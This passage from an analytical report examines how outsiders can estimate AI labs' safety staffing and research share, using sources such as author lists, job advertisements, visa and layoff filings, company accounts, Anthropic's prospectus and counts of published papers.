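Mistaken identity is a bigger worry. All 201 people are credited on papers from DeepSeek, which is based in China, yet 30 of them have a latest affiliation outside China, including Boston Children's Hospital and an American health care provider. Some may have left DeepSeek or collaborated from abroad, but it seems likelier that OpenAlex merged several of them with other people of the same name.

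The study also lists Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, among those who moved back and forth between China and the United States more than once. That is unlikely for someone who had spent years running a Chinese hedge fund, and the researchers don't describe any check for people who share a name.

These errors would make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. The opposite error can occur when a catalog of publications misses people who took a master's degree in America without publishing there, so the study counts them as having spent their whole career in China. It's hard to tell which kind of error is larger.

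In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update that added two more DeepSeek papers, from December 2025 and April 2026, bringing the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had been only at Chinese institutions, a slightly smaller share than before. But the share of authors without known affiliations had grown from 10% to 24%. The true figure for all 356 could be from 41% to 65%, so the small decline is weak evidence of a real change.

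#### What DeepSeek's headings add

Zegart and Johnston also record how DeepSeek grouped its contributors, and the headings changed from paper to paper.

| Paper | Date | Authors | Headings and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 86 | Data annotation 36, business 8, compliance 7, design 2 (none of them authors) |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 156 | Research and engineering 105, data annotation 31, business and compliance 18, mixed 2 |
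| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 39 | Core contributors 4, contributors 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 197 | Research and engineering 148, data annotation 30, business and compliance 17, mixed 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 194 | Core contributors 18, contributors 176 |

The V2 and V3 reports use the same headings, so an outsider can compare them. In seven months, the research and engineering group grew by 43 people, or 41%, while the other two groups each shrank by one. That looks like growth in technical staff, although V3 was a bigger project and may have involved more of DeepSeek's existing staff.

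In the first paper, DeepSeek thanked 53 annotators, designers and other staff without making them authors, much as OpenAI had done with its InstructGPT contractors. Forty of the 53 became authors of later DeepSeek papers, probably without changing jobs, so a new name on an author list can reflect a change in the rules for authorship rather than a change of role.

None of the headings is for safety, alignment or red teaming. The closest is compliance, which had seven people in the first paper before DeepSeek merged it with business. People listed under research and engineering may have trained the models to refuse harmful requests, so readers can't use the lists to count the people who worked on safety.

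Zegart and Johnston interpret the core contributors as a leadership tier. Those contributors may lead the research, but the study's table does not mark Liang, who runs the company, as core for R1. The table also has errors. It marks only one of the four core contributors to DeepSeek-Coder-V2 as core for R1, while the study's text lists all four as core for R1.

In its V3 and R1 reports, DeepSeek puts an asterisk next to the names of people who have left the team. They keep the credit for their work, and readers don't mistake them for current staff. It would help outsiders a great deal if other labs did the same. OpenAI's GPT-4o card, published about three months after Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left, lists both under "Additional Leadership" without indicating that they had gone.

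The marks also matter for interpreting the Hoover update, in which 31 people appear on all seven papers, the same number that appeared on all of the first five. These are presumably the same people, since anyone on all seven must have been on the first five. Some of them may have left before the latest paper came out, so the count doesn't show that DeepSeek kept its entire central group.

### Better for careers than for teams

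Researchers studying careers need only a name, an employer and a date from an author list, because they can find the rest in other sources. They can check each person separately, and a few mistakes among 200 people won't change a percentage much. Even Google's list of 3,295 names would work for a study like Zegart and Johnston's, although telling apart people with the same name would take far longer. ByteDance's aliases would be a bigger problem, because researchers need real names to look people up.

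Researchers studying teams need to know who worked with whom, on what and for which manager. Publication databases contain only fragments of this information, mostly for people who write papers together, so most of it has to come from the contributor list. If the labs leave out roles, researchers can't recover them by collecting more names.

The two kinds of study can be combined where a lab has published roles. A researcher could trace the later jobs of the 45 people listed under safety for GPT-4o and compare them with those of an equally large group from the rest of the list. This would show whether OpenAI was losing safety staff faster than other staff more reliably than comparing the GPT-4 and o1 lists, because it would identify people who had stayed but worked on something else. Running the same test for Gemini 2.5 would first require working out which contributors did safety work.

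## 2025 and 2026: job advertisements and official filings

A lab that leaves roles out of its author lists still has to describe jobs to the people it wants to hire. Its advertisements usually include the team's name, the duties, the location and the pay, and occasionally the manager's title, but rarely the size of the team. California requires employers with 15 or more staff to include a pay range, and most American labs recruit there.

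### OpenAI's search for a head of preparedness

In late December 2025, Sam Altman announced on X that OpenAI was hiring a head of preparedness. Fortune (2025) reported that the job paid $555,000 a year plus equity.

OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* advertisement puts the job in the Safety Systems department. The new head would lead "a small, high-impact team" and be directly responsible for tests of dangerous abilities, threat models (accounts of how a model could cause severe harm) and safeguards. Others in Safety Systems and elsewhere in the company would help, so the team's headcount would leave out many people who do preparedness work.

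The head would also have to ensure that test results "directly inform launch decisions". This duty doesn't include the authority to make those decisions. The advertisement doesn't identify who makes them or give the title of the head's manager.

Altman's post described the job somewhat differently from the advertisement. He mentioned the effect of models on users' mental health, while the advertisement mentions mental health only among the employee benefits and gives cyber and bio as its two examples of risk areas. Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness* (2025) discussed the vacancy in the context of a year of accusations about users' mental health, including wrongful death lawsuits. The job may have been broader than its description, or Altman may have been answering critics.

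### Where OpenAI's safety teams begin and end

OpenAI's other safety advertisements show that preparedness and alignment research are no longer clearly separate. For example, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, online in October 2026, advertises a job on the preparedness team in San Francisco or London at $380,000 to $500,000. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The researcher would work on ways to oversee models more capable than people, automated searches for misaligned behavior, and tests of whether monitors can catch a scheming model.

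Much of this resembles the agenda of the disbanded Superalignment team. Someone who counted all preparedness staff as testers and looked for alignment researchers elsewhere would put this researcher in the wrong group. The overlap also means that work on a topic can continue after the team named for it is disbanded, although one advertisement doesn't show that as many people work on it as before. The duties include securing "buy-in from other staff at OpenAI when necessary", which suggests that the researcher will often have to persuade people rather than instruct them.

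None of the pretraining tasks on the GPT-4 contributor list was for safety. OpenAI's later job advertisement for a *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a team within Safety Systems that tests base models for unsafe behavior during training and changes pretraining to make them safer. If OpenAI published a similar list today, this team's members could reasonably appear under pretraining, safety or both.

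The third case is OpenAI's advertisement for a *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems*, who joins the Trustworthy AI team and leads the writing of the system cards, working with researchers, red teamers, lawyers and product marketing staff. The pay is $220,000 to $245,000, all of it well below the researcher's range. The advertisement is some confirmation that the people who write a system card are often not the people who test the model.

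OpenAI lists the editor's job under "Marketing" and several other safety jobs outside the safety department, including *Data Scientist, Preparedness* and *Technical Program Manager, Safety Systems Engineering*. It lists a similar coordinating job, *Program Manager, Safety*, under Safety Systems.

| Job | Team named in the text | Department label |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Preparedness | Preparedness | Safety Systems |
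| Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety | Preparedness | Safety Systems |
| Data Scientist, Preparedness | Preparedness | Data Science |
| Researcher, Pretraining Safety | Pretraining Safety | Safety Systems |
| Safety Transparency Editor | Trustworthy AI | Marketing |
| Technical Program Manager | Safety Systems | Technical Program Management |
| Program Manager, Safety | Safety Systems | Safety Systems |

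Counting openings by department label would find four of these seven jobs. Searching the titles for "safety" would find five and miss two of the three preparedness jobs. These seven advertisements were picked for their subject, so they can't show how common the problem is across OpenAI's careers page, but anyone who wants a count of safety openings has to read each advertisement in full.

When Anthropic advertised for alignment researchers in 2025, it named Interpretability, Fine-Tuning and the Frontier Red Team as other teams they would work with. Alignment and fine-tuning were therefore separate teams at Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's alignment team did the fine-tuning for InstructGPT in 2022, so a comparison of the two companies' "alignment teams" would cover groups with different jobs.

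### Epoch AI's study of open roles

In early March 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, collected the open roles at leading labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the roles by type of work in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*

| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
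|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Of which, technical help for customers adopting AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | not given | 12% | not given | 7% |

Sales had become the largest category at both companies. Its share rose by 14 percentage points at Anthropic and 10 at OpenAI, so the other categories' combined share must have fallen by the same amount at each. Research may well have been one of the categories that lost share, but the study gives its share at only one date, which isn't enough to show a decline.

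There is no category for safety, so safety researchers presumably count under research, while the data scientist and the editor would probably fall under other categories. The 7% at OpenAI is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for safety hiring.

OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, which Denain and Hutcheson give as 3% of its listings. That implies about 700 listings in total, or between 600 and 840 allowing for rounding. Research made up 7% of them, which is roughly 40 to 60 openings, or perhaps two or three for every chip job.

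Denain and Hutcheson also warn that job postings show a company's hiring plans rather than its current staff. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and a single listing for a research engineer could lead to one hire, ten hires or none. They also found it hard to tell whether a job on an existing product meant the company was extending that product or building something new, and infrastructure jobs often served several products at once.

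#### A smaller share and a larger staff

Even if research's share of openings did fall, the research staff could have been growing faster than before. Suppose a lab starts with 500 employees, 100 of them researchers, and fills every opening while nobody leaves.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openings | 100 | 400 |
| Research openings | 20 (20%) | 40 (10%) |
| Employees at the end of the year | 600 | 1,000 |
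| Researchers at the end of the year | 120 (20%) | 160 (16%) |

Research's share of job openings halves in the second year, but the lab hires twice as many researchers as in the first. Researchers' share of the company's staff also falls, but by much less than one would infer from the openings.

A snapshot of a careers page also overrepresents jobs that take a long time to fill. If a lab hires ten researchers and ten salespeople a month, but a research vacancy stays open for one month and a sales vacancy for three, the page will show about 10 research jobs and 30 sales jobs on any given day. Research would appear to be a quarter of hiring when it is half.

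#### Work that belongs to someone else

Denain and Hutcheson could learn little about sales at DeepMind, because Google's existing sales organization distributes its models. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce and label training data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had no such dedicated roles. This comparison overstates the difference, because other labs also use human labelers but tend to hire contractors or recruit them less visibly.

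A lab that advertises few safety jobs may be getting safety work done by people it doesn't employ. A lab inside a large company can rely on the parent's security and abuse teams, and any lab can pay an outside firm to red-team a model. Neither kind of help would appear on the lab's own careers page.

### US visa wage filings

An American company that wants to employ a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa must first file a labor condition application with the Department of Labor. In it, the employer promises to pay at least the higher of the local going rate for the occupation and what it pays similar employees. The application lists the employer, job title, occupation code, workplace and salary, but not the worker's name. The department normally decides within seven working days and publishes the data every quarter, so outsiders can usually see an application within a few months of its filing.

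Journalists use these records to find out what labs pay. In filings from early 2025, Business Insider found 14 technical employees at Anthropic, with an average salary of about $390,000, and 29 at OpenAI, averaging about $290,000. These figures exclude equity, which can be worth more than the salary. The samples are also very small, since Anthropic alone had over 900 employees by then. The number of applications can also differ from the number of people, because one application can cover several workers and an employee who moves or renews a visa may need another.

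Safety staff are almost impossible to identify. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the title "member of technical staff" for a wide range of researchers and engineers, and the government's occupation codes have no category for AI safety. The records for a red teamer and a chip designer could look the same apart from their pay.

### Mass-layoff notices

The federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A mass layoff generally means at least 50 people at one site, if they are at least a third of its staff, or at least 500 people whatever their share. California's version has no one-third condition. Employers send the notice to the workers and the state, and it typically lists the site, the date and the number of people affected in each job. States often post the notices within days or weeks, sooner than other official records become available.

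In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, Superintelligence Labs. Its layoff notice to Washington state covered roughly 100 people and listed their job titles and offices. The other 500 or so worked elsewhere, and adding up the notices from every state would still leave out anyone abroad or at a site where the cuts were too small to require a notice. Outsiders learned which teams were affected from the press, which reported that Meta cut jobs in its long-standing research lab, AI product teams and infrastructure staff, but not in the new group building its most advanced models.

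Job titles such as "software engineer" and "research scientist" don't show who works on safety. A layoff notice can also overstate departures, because some of the people it counts may move to other jobs in the company. Meta encouraged the people it was laying off to apply for such jobs, as OpenAI did with its AGI Readiness team.

The threshold matters even more for safety teams because they are small. Dismissing OpenAI's entire Superalignment team of about 25 people, for example, would not have required a notice on its own, so the absence of a layoff notice is not evidence that a lab has kept its safety team.

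### UK company accounts

Britain requires more detail from private companies than the United States does. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company that is not small must report its average number of employees during the year, divided into categories, along with its total wages, social security costs and pension costs. The directors choose the categories based on how they organize the business. They could include one for safety research, but the law doesn't require it.

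DeepMind, which began in London, has filed accounts of this kind for years. Its 2019 accounts included about £467 million for staff and related costs, at a company of roughly 1,000 people. That works out to about £467,000 per person, which isn't average pay because "related costs" covers more than salaries. The total also doesn't show how many of those people were safety researchers.

The accounts reached the public in December 2020, nearly a year after the period they described. A private company normally has nine months to file. Averaging headcount over the year adds to the delay when a company is growing. If a lab starts January with 100 employees and adds ten a month, it has 210 in December, but its average for the year is 155. Someone who reads that figure the following September sees a headcount the lab passed more than a year earlier.

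Since Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain research group in 2023, the British company's accounts have been an even worse guide to the size of Google DeepMind, because many of its staff work for Google in other countries. The accounts of American labs' British subsidiaries also leave out staff elsewhere. For example, OpenAI was recruiting for its preparedness team in both San Francisco and London, and British accounts would cover only the London employees.

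### The Anthropic prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a registration statement, Form S-1, which includes a prospectus for investors. The company must disclose its number of employees and describe how it manages its workforce, where these matter to investors, but it doesn't have to break down the headcount by function.

The delay can be long, because a company may submit drafts confidentially while the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews them, and outsiders learn nothing about its staff from these drafts until it makes a version public. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft on June 1, 2026. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26, almost five months later. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

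Before Anthropic published its prospectus, outsiders depended on journalists even for its total headcount. The Information reported that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. The prospectus listed roughly 940 Anthropic employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

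Revenue figures offer a rough check on the 5,300. Multiplying 5,300 by $6.6 million gives about $35 billion for the year to September 2026. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its third quarter at $16.8 billion. That leaves about $1.9 billion for the last quarter of 2025, which is consistent with the $4.6 billion that *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) gives for all of 2025.

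EconoTimes's staff figures cover the whole company, so safety staff can't be separated from the rest. Denain and Hutcheson's study does allow a guess about research. Anthropic grew by about 4,360 people between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If 12% of them were researchers, the same share as in the March 2026 job openings, that would be about 520 people, more than half of the company's staff at the start of the period. Research's real share of hiring could easily have been double or half that, but the research staff would have grown unless the share was extremely low.

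Spending on staff is a worse measure of growth than headcount. Anthropic's personnel costs were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier. Stock-based pay accounts for $1.9 billion of the increase. Anthropic attributes that to hiring, but the value of stock awards also depends on the company's valuation, which had risen steeply. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same period. Knowing how much of that went to safety research would be much more informative than knowing the number of staff, as the argument over OpenAI's 20% promise showed. No rule requires a lab to publish that figure.

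Numbers in a prospectus can also have different dates. When Anthropic published its prospectus, the headcount was less than four weeks old, but the detailed financial results stopped at the end of June. Mowshowitz expected an amendment to add third-quarter results.

The prospectus contains more information about authority than the other filings. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and describes it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. These arrangements for choosing directors don't determine whether a safety team can hold back a model.

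By late November 2026, Anthropic was a public company worth about $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). It must now file annual reports under similar disclosure rules, so outsiders should get a new staff total every year.

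## 2022 to 2026: counting safety staff and safety papers

A prospectus gives a lab's total headcount but not how many employees work on safety, so a few outsiders have tried to estimate that number. Others have counted safety papers, which are easier to find than people. Anyone who turns either count into a percentage has to decide what qualifies as safety work and which total to divide by, and the published figures probably differ more because of those decisions than because of counting mistakes.

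### A count of the whole field

In 2022, one analyst estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety research and about 100 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. In September 2025, the same analyst estimated roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The analyst used an AI research tool to find organizations, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each one worked on safety.

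Only a small part of the technical total is at the companies that build frontier models.

| Company | Technical safety FTEs | Governance FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | not listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | not listed |

The four companies have 90 of the 620 technical FTEs at active organizations, or about 15%. The British government's AI Security Institute has 50, more than any one of the four.

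One reader was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low and asked how the analyst had chosen them. The analyst had looked at each lab's research agenda and publications and included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). The analyst conceded that the labs had grown quickly and the figures might be too low. The count also left out many other employees who might work on safety some of the time.

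The figure for OpenAI looks low too. OpenAI credited 69 people for safety work on o1 a year earlier, more than four times the analyst's 15. But 15 is close to Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that about 16 people working on AGI safety were left in August 2024. The analyst seems to have counted something like long-term research and left out most of the people who test and protect current models.

Other readers objected to the field-wide totals. An academic argued that the analyst had counted only people at AI safety organizations, leaving out the many researchers who do safety work without using the label. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the analyst had listed at 25 FTEs, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The analyst accepted both points. The list also includes the nonprofit Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.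 These problems don't rule out real growth since 2022, but some of the increase may come from a more thorough search.

### What Google DeepMind's staff have disclosed

Even people inside Google DeepMind have given a range rather than an exact count of how many colleagues work on safety. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) describe a team split between alignment research and Frontier Safety, which tested models for dangerous abilities and wrote the company's policy on severe risks. They reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to the time of writing, but did not give its size.

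A team member told a reader who asked that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundary. The growth rates came from one "specific but arbitrary" boundary, and the team member expected other boundaries to give similar rates. None of these figures included people working on present-day safety or on making models harder to trick.

The team grew by 39% and then by 37%, so it had almost doubled since the start of 2023 (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90). Dividing 30 to 50 people by 1.90 gives a team of 16 to 26 at that point. The growth figure is more reliable than the headcount, because a definition of the team that leaves out a third of the relevant people in both years does not change the growth rate.

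The team was also part of a larger AI Safety and Alignment organization. That organization included Gemini Safety, which trained the current Gemini models to behave safely, and a group that worked on representing different values and viewpoints. Shah and colleagues give no headcount for either group. Two outsiders writing about "DeepMind's safety team" could therefore mean groups of quite different sizes.

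These statements support the reader who thought the 2025 analysis had undercounted DeepMind. The analysis's figure of 30 was at the bottom of the range the team member had given about a year before. If the team had grown by another 37% since then, the range would have been 41 to 69. It may have grown more slowly, but 30 would probably be a good estimate only if the team had stopped growing or shrunk.

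By July 2026, the safety team's boundary was harder to draw. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) again give no headcount, and this time no growth rate. They report that Frontier Safety, once largely their own team's work, is now spread across "a huge number of teams across Google". Some of their researchers also now work closely with the teams that train Gemini, on the kind of current problem they used to avoid because it took so much effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks.

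Rohin Shah, who leads the team, had described the same shift in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025. He said the team increasingly needed people to implement obvious improvements in Gemini rather than work out the ideal method and write a paper about it. Shah also thought that practical alignment research, which fixes problems in current models and the next few, looks very similar to research that makes models more capable. An engineer who adds a monitoring system to Gemini may do a lot for safety, but an outsider looking at job titles would have no reason to count that person as safety staff.

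In early 2025, someone apparently answering for the team wrote under one of its recruitment posts that DeepMind did more capabilities research than AGI safety research, but that the ratio wasn't easy to find out. Outside estimates that give this ratio to one decimal place therefore warrant some skepticism.

### The figure of 3.4%

The best-known ratio comes from Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Olson (2026) suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Olson also compared the investment in safety jobs to a rounding error next to the money spent on making the systems more powerful, but called the underlying estimate rough.

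The figures usually cited from Olson's column are secondhand. According to Mentat's short commentary *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined staff of more than 11,000. Mentat adds that the counting method is undisclosed and that safety roles are undefined. It would therefore be unwise to rely heavily on the 3.4% estimate.

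Outsiders can at least check whether the figures are consistent. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three, which leaves around 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees that month, according to a Financial Times report that Evans (2026) summarizes, so safety staff would be 4.4% of its workforce. That is plausible, but the companies differ widely, which the average does not show.

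The 200 is harder to reconcile with the 15 technical FTEs (25 with governance) in the field-wide analysis from six months earlier. OpenAI can't have hired safety staff that fast, so the larger figure must include jobs that the smaller one leaves out, presumably refusal training and pre-release testing, and possibly trust and safety.

#### A total that keeps moving

Total headcount, the denominator for the share of staff working on safety, also changed quickly. Evans reports that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. In an earlier column, *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, Olson put OpenAI's workforce at double Anthropic's, which implies about 2,250 people at Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus put its headcount at 5,300 by the end of September.

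If OpenAI carries out its plan and the other two companies keep the remaining 4,250 or so of the 11,000 employees, the four companies would have about 17,550 employees.

| | Safety staff | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, as reported | 373 | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| Later, no new safety staff | 373 | 17,550 | 2.1% |
| Later, 100 more safety staff | 473 | 17,550 | 2.7% |
| Later, same share as in March | 597 | 17,550 | 3.4% |

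In the third row, the labs have expanded their safety teams by more than a quarter, but safety staff's share of the workforce has still fallen. Whether that counts as neglect depends on who else the labs hired. Sales was the largest category of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic in March. A new salesperson lowers the safety share as much as a new pretraining engineer does, but only the engineer makes the models more powerful.

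A plan is not a headcount, of course. A press organization chart of OpenAI, updated in July 2026, still gave roughly 4,500 employees.

#### Reorganizations

Managers can also change the count of safety staff without hiring or dismissing anybody. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes two reorganizations at OpenAI. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the six members to research and product teams. Later that year, after the head of safety systems left, OpenAI had its safety teams report to a vice president for "research and safety".

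Someone who counts by team name would have recorded a loss of six safety staff in February, whatever those six people did next. The second change could produce a sudden, false increase if the vice president's department also includes researchers who don't work on safety and an outsider counts everyone in it as safety staff.

### One invented lab, ten percentages

The percentage of a lab's staff who work on safety can vary widely depending on who is counted, even when the staff stay the same. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, including 900 technical staff who build and study models. Of those 900, 75 work full time on alignment research or tests for severe dangers. Another 100 work in post-training and spend a fifth of their time on safety, for instance on refusals. The lab also has 120 trust and safety staff, who are not among the 900.

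| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of all employees | Share of technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time researchers and testers | 75 | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| Plus post-training staff, by working time | 95 | 3.2% | 10.6% |
| Plus post-training staff, as whole people | 175 | 5.8% | 19.4% |
| Full-time researchers and testers, plus trust and safety | 195 | 6.5% | 19.1% |
| All three groups, as whole people | 295 | 9.8% | 28.9% |

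The last column counts trust and safety staff as technical in the two rows that include them, which raises the technical total from 900 to 1,020. Otherwise the numerator would include people who aren't in the denominator.

Ten accurate figures for the lab's safety share range from 2.5% to 28.9%. Broadening the definition of safety roughly quadruples the share of all employees. Counting safety staff as a share of technical staff instead of all employees roughly triples the figure. The GPT-4 contributor list had a similar range, from 9% to 34%, for much the same reasons.

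Part-time safety work is the hardest to count. The 100 people in post-training, who spend a fifth of their time on safety, count as 100 safety staff by headcount but 20 by time spent. Measuring time is fairer, but outsiders can't know that fraction, and even the lab may not know it unless its engineers fill in timesheets.

The choice of definition can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second lab, also with 3,000 employees, has 100 full-time researchers and testers but no trust and safety staff, because its parent company does that work. The second lab ranks higher under the narrow definition (3.3% against 2.5%) but lower when trust and safety staff are included (3.3% against 6.5%). Google DeepMind may be in a similar position.

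### Counting papers

Papers are public, dated and name their authors, so outsiders can check a count of them in a way they can't check a count of staff. In the first count, researchers at a think tank found 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 on what the researchers called safe AI development, meaning work to make large-scale harm from misuse or accidents unlikely. They sorted the papers into nine approaches. The count has no denominator, so it doesn't show what share of the labs' papers were about safety.

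They also asked what a company stood to gain from each approach, for example a better reputation, less trouble with regulators, or a more useful product. For three approaches they found few papers or none, and little reason to expect more:

- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them
- the safety of several AI systems interacting with one another
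- systems designed to be safe from the start.

This is useful evidence about which safety problems the labs neglect. But 80 papers in 31 months is less than one per lab per month, and readers can't tell what share of the labs' research that is, because the researchers did not count the labs' other papers.

#### A denominator that leaves out the numerator

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model, o3-mini, to help identify the papers about safety and reliability, and found 1,178, or 12.5%.

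Their summary table lists 383 safety papers and 2,157 papers under "All Generative AI" for the companies, and 795 and 6,104 for the universities. These four numbers add up to 9,439, the size of the whole collection, so the "All" row must leave out the safety papers. Safety papers therefore make up 15.1% of the companies' papers (383 of 2,540) and 11.5% of the universities'. Dividing by the "All" row alone gives 17.8% and 13.0%, which are too high.

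The companies thus devote a somewhat larger share of their published work to safety than the universities do. But Strauss and colleagues define safety broadly, to include topics such as bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They argue that companies focus on testing and aligning models before release and neglect what happens afterwards. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses.

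#### Whose paper is it?

A tracker published in 2026 covers papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its makers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers by title and abstract, and 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, were classified as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although one of the three conferences had not yet taken place that year.

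The tracker's overall share is about a third of the 12.5% that Strauss and colleagues found. Its makers put fairness and truthfulness in separate categories and divided by all machine learning papers rather than only those on generative AI, so the two figures don't really conflict.

A lab's count of safety papers depends on how credit is assigned. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers but leads only 42. The tracker's makers treated a company as leading a paper only if its own staff led it, so one DeepMind researcher among university authors was not enough. Strauss and colleagues instead split each paper among institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each.

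A paper might have ten authors, two from DeepMind and the rest, including the lead author, from a university. DeepMind gets no credit if only lead authors count, one paper if any author counts, and a fifth of a paper if credit is split equally. The choice of method matters for DeepMind because its staff often help with outside research. Shah and Farquhar report that their team there advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. Counting only lead authors ignores this help, while counting any author gives a few hours of advice as much credit as a year of research.

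The tracker can't show what share of DeepMind's own papers is about safety, because its makers identified institutions only for the safety papers. The rise to 8.3% isn't evidence about the labs' priorities either, because most of the growth came from researchers outside the safety organizations and funders on the makers' list. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 were linked to a listed organization or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where a good deal of safety research appears.

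### Finke's comparison of three labs

Lennart Finke tried to compare the labs more directly in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* Finke wrote a program to collect 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, dating back to 2016, 86 posts from Anthropic's blog, dating back to 2021, and 233 entries from DeepMind's list of publications, which starts in 2023. Finke then used a Google model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety items changed over time.

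The trends went against the labs' reputations. OpenAI's safety share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was clearly falling. Finke concluded from this decline that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dated mostly from around 2023.

Finke acknowledged the weaknesses, describing the result as an accurate measurement of something dubiously connected to what one wants to know. A post on a company's front page is not equivalent to a listed paper, and OpenAI seemed to set a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic did. The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying one could change a typical year's safety share by 17 percentage points. Rounding also loses information, because ten titles that each have a 40% chance of being about safety count as zero safety posts instead of the expected four.

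#### The missing blog

A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate blog, which Finke's program did not visit. The reader listed posts that appeared only there. Finke accepted the point, said a second version would be needed, and published the model's classifications so that others could check them.

The omission could be large enough to change the conclusion. Suppose 40 of the 86 Anthropic posts were about safety, a share of 47%, and the program missed 30 more safety posts. Including them would raise the share to 70 out of 116, or 60%. If Anthropic had gradually moved its alignment posts to the separate blog, the program would have found a falling safety share even with no change in its research. Until somebody repeats the analysis with both blogs, the decline at Anthropic is not good evidence of a change in its priorities.

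#### The missing capabilities research

Another reader objected that labs publish very little of the research that makes their best models more capable, a problem that adding a second blog would not solve. DeepMind also does a lot of scientific work unrelated to Gemini and can publish it freely, which makes its safety share look smaller than other labs'. The reader thought the important question was how much of the work on frontier language models is about safety, and that public sources can't answer it.

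Finke had expected successful results to come out within about six months. He asked whether choosing the public data more carefully would be enough or whether private data would be needed. The reader replied that it would unfortunately take private data, because frontier labs rarely share this kind of research, though practice varies between them.

A strong objection to counting papers is that a lab may publish different proportions of its safety and capabilities research. For example, a hypothetical lab completes 40 safety projects and 400 capabilities projects in a year, so safety is 9% of its research. It publishes half of the safety projects and 5% of the capabilities projects, or 20 papers of each kind, so an outsider counts a safety share of 50%. The next year, the lab does the same research but publishes 10% of its capabilities projects. The outsider now finds 20 safety papers out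 of 60 and reports that the share has dropped to 33%.

Strauss and colleagues partly avoid the problem with DeepMind's scientific work by searching for papers that mention language models and related terms. Like all outsiders, they can't count work the companies keep private.

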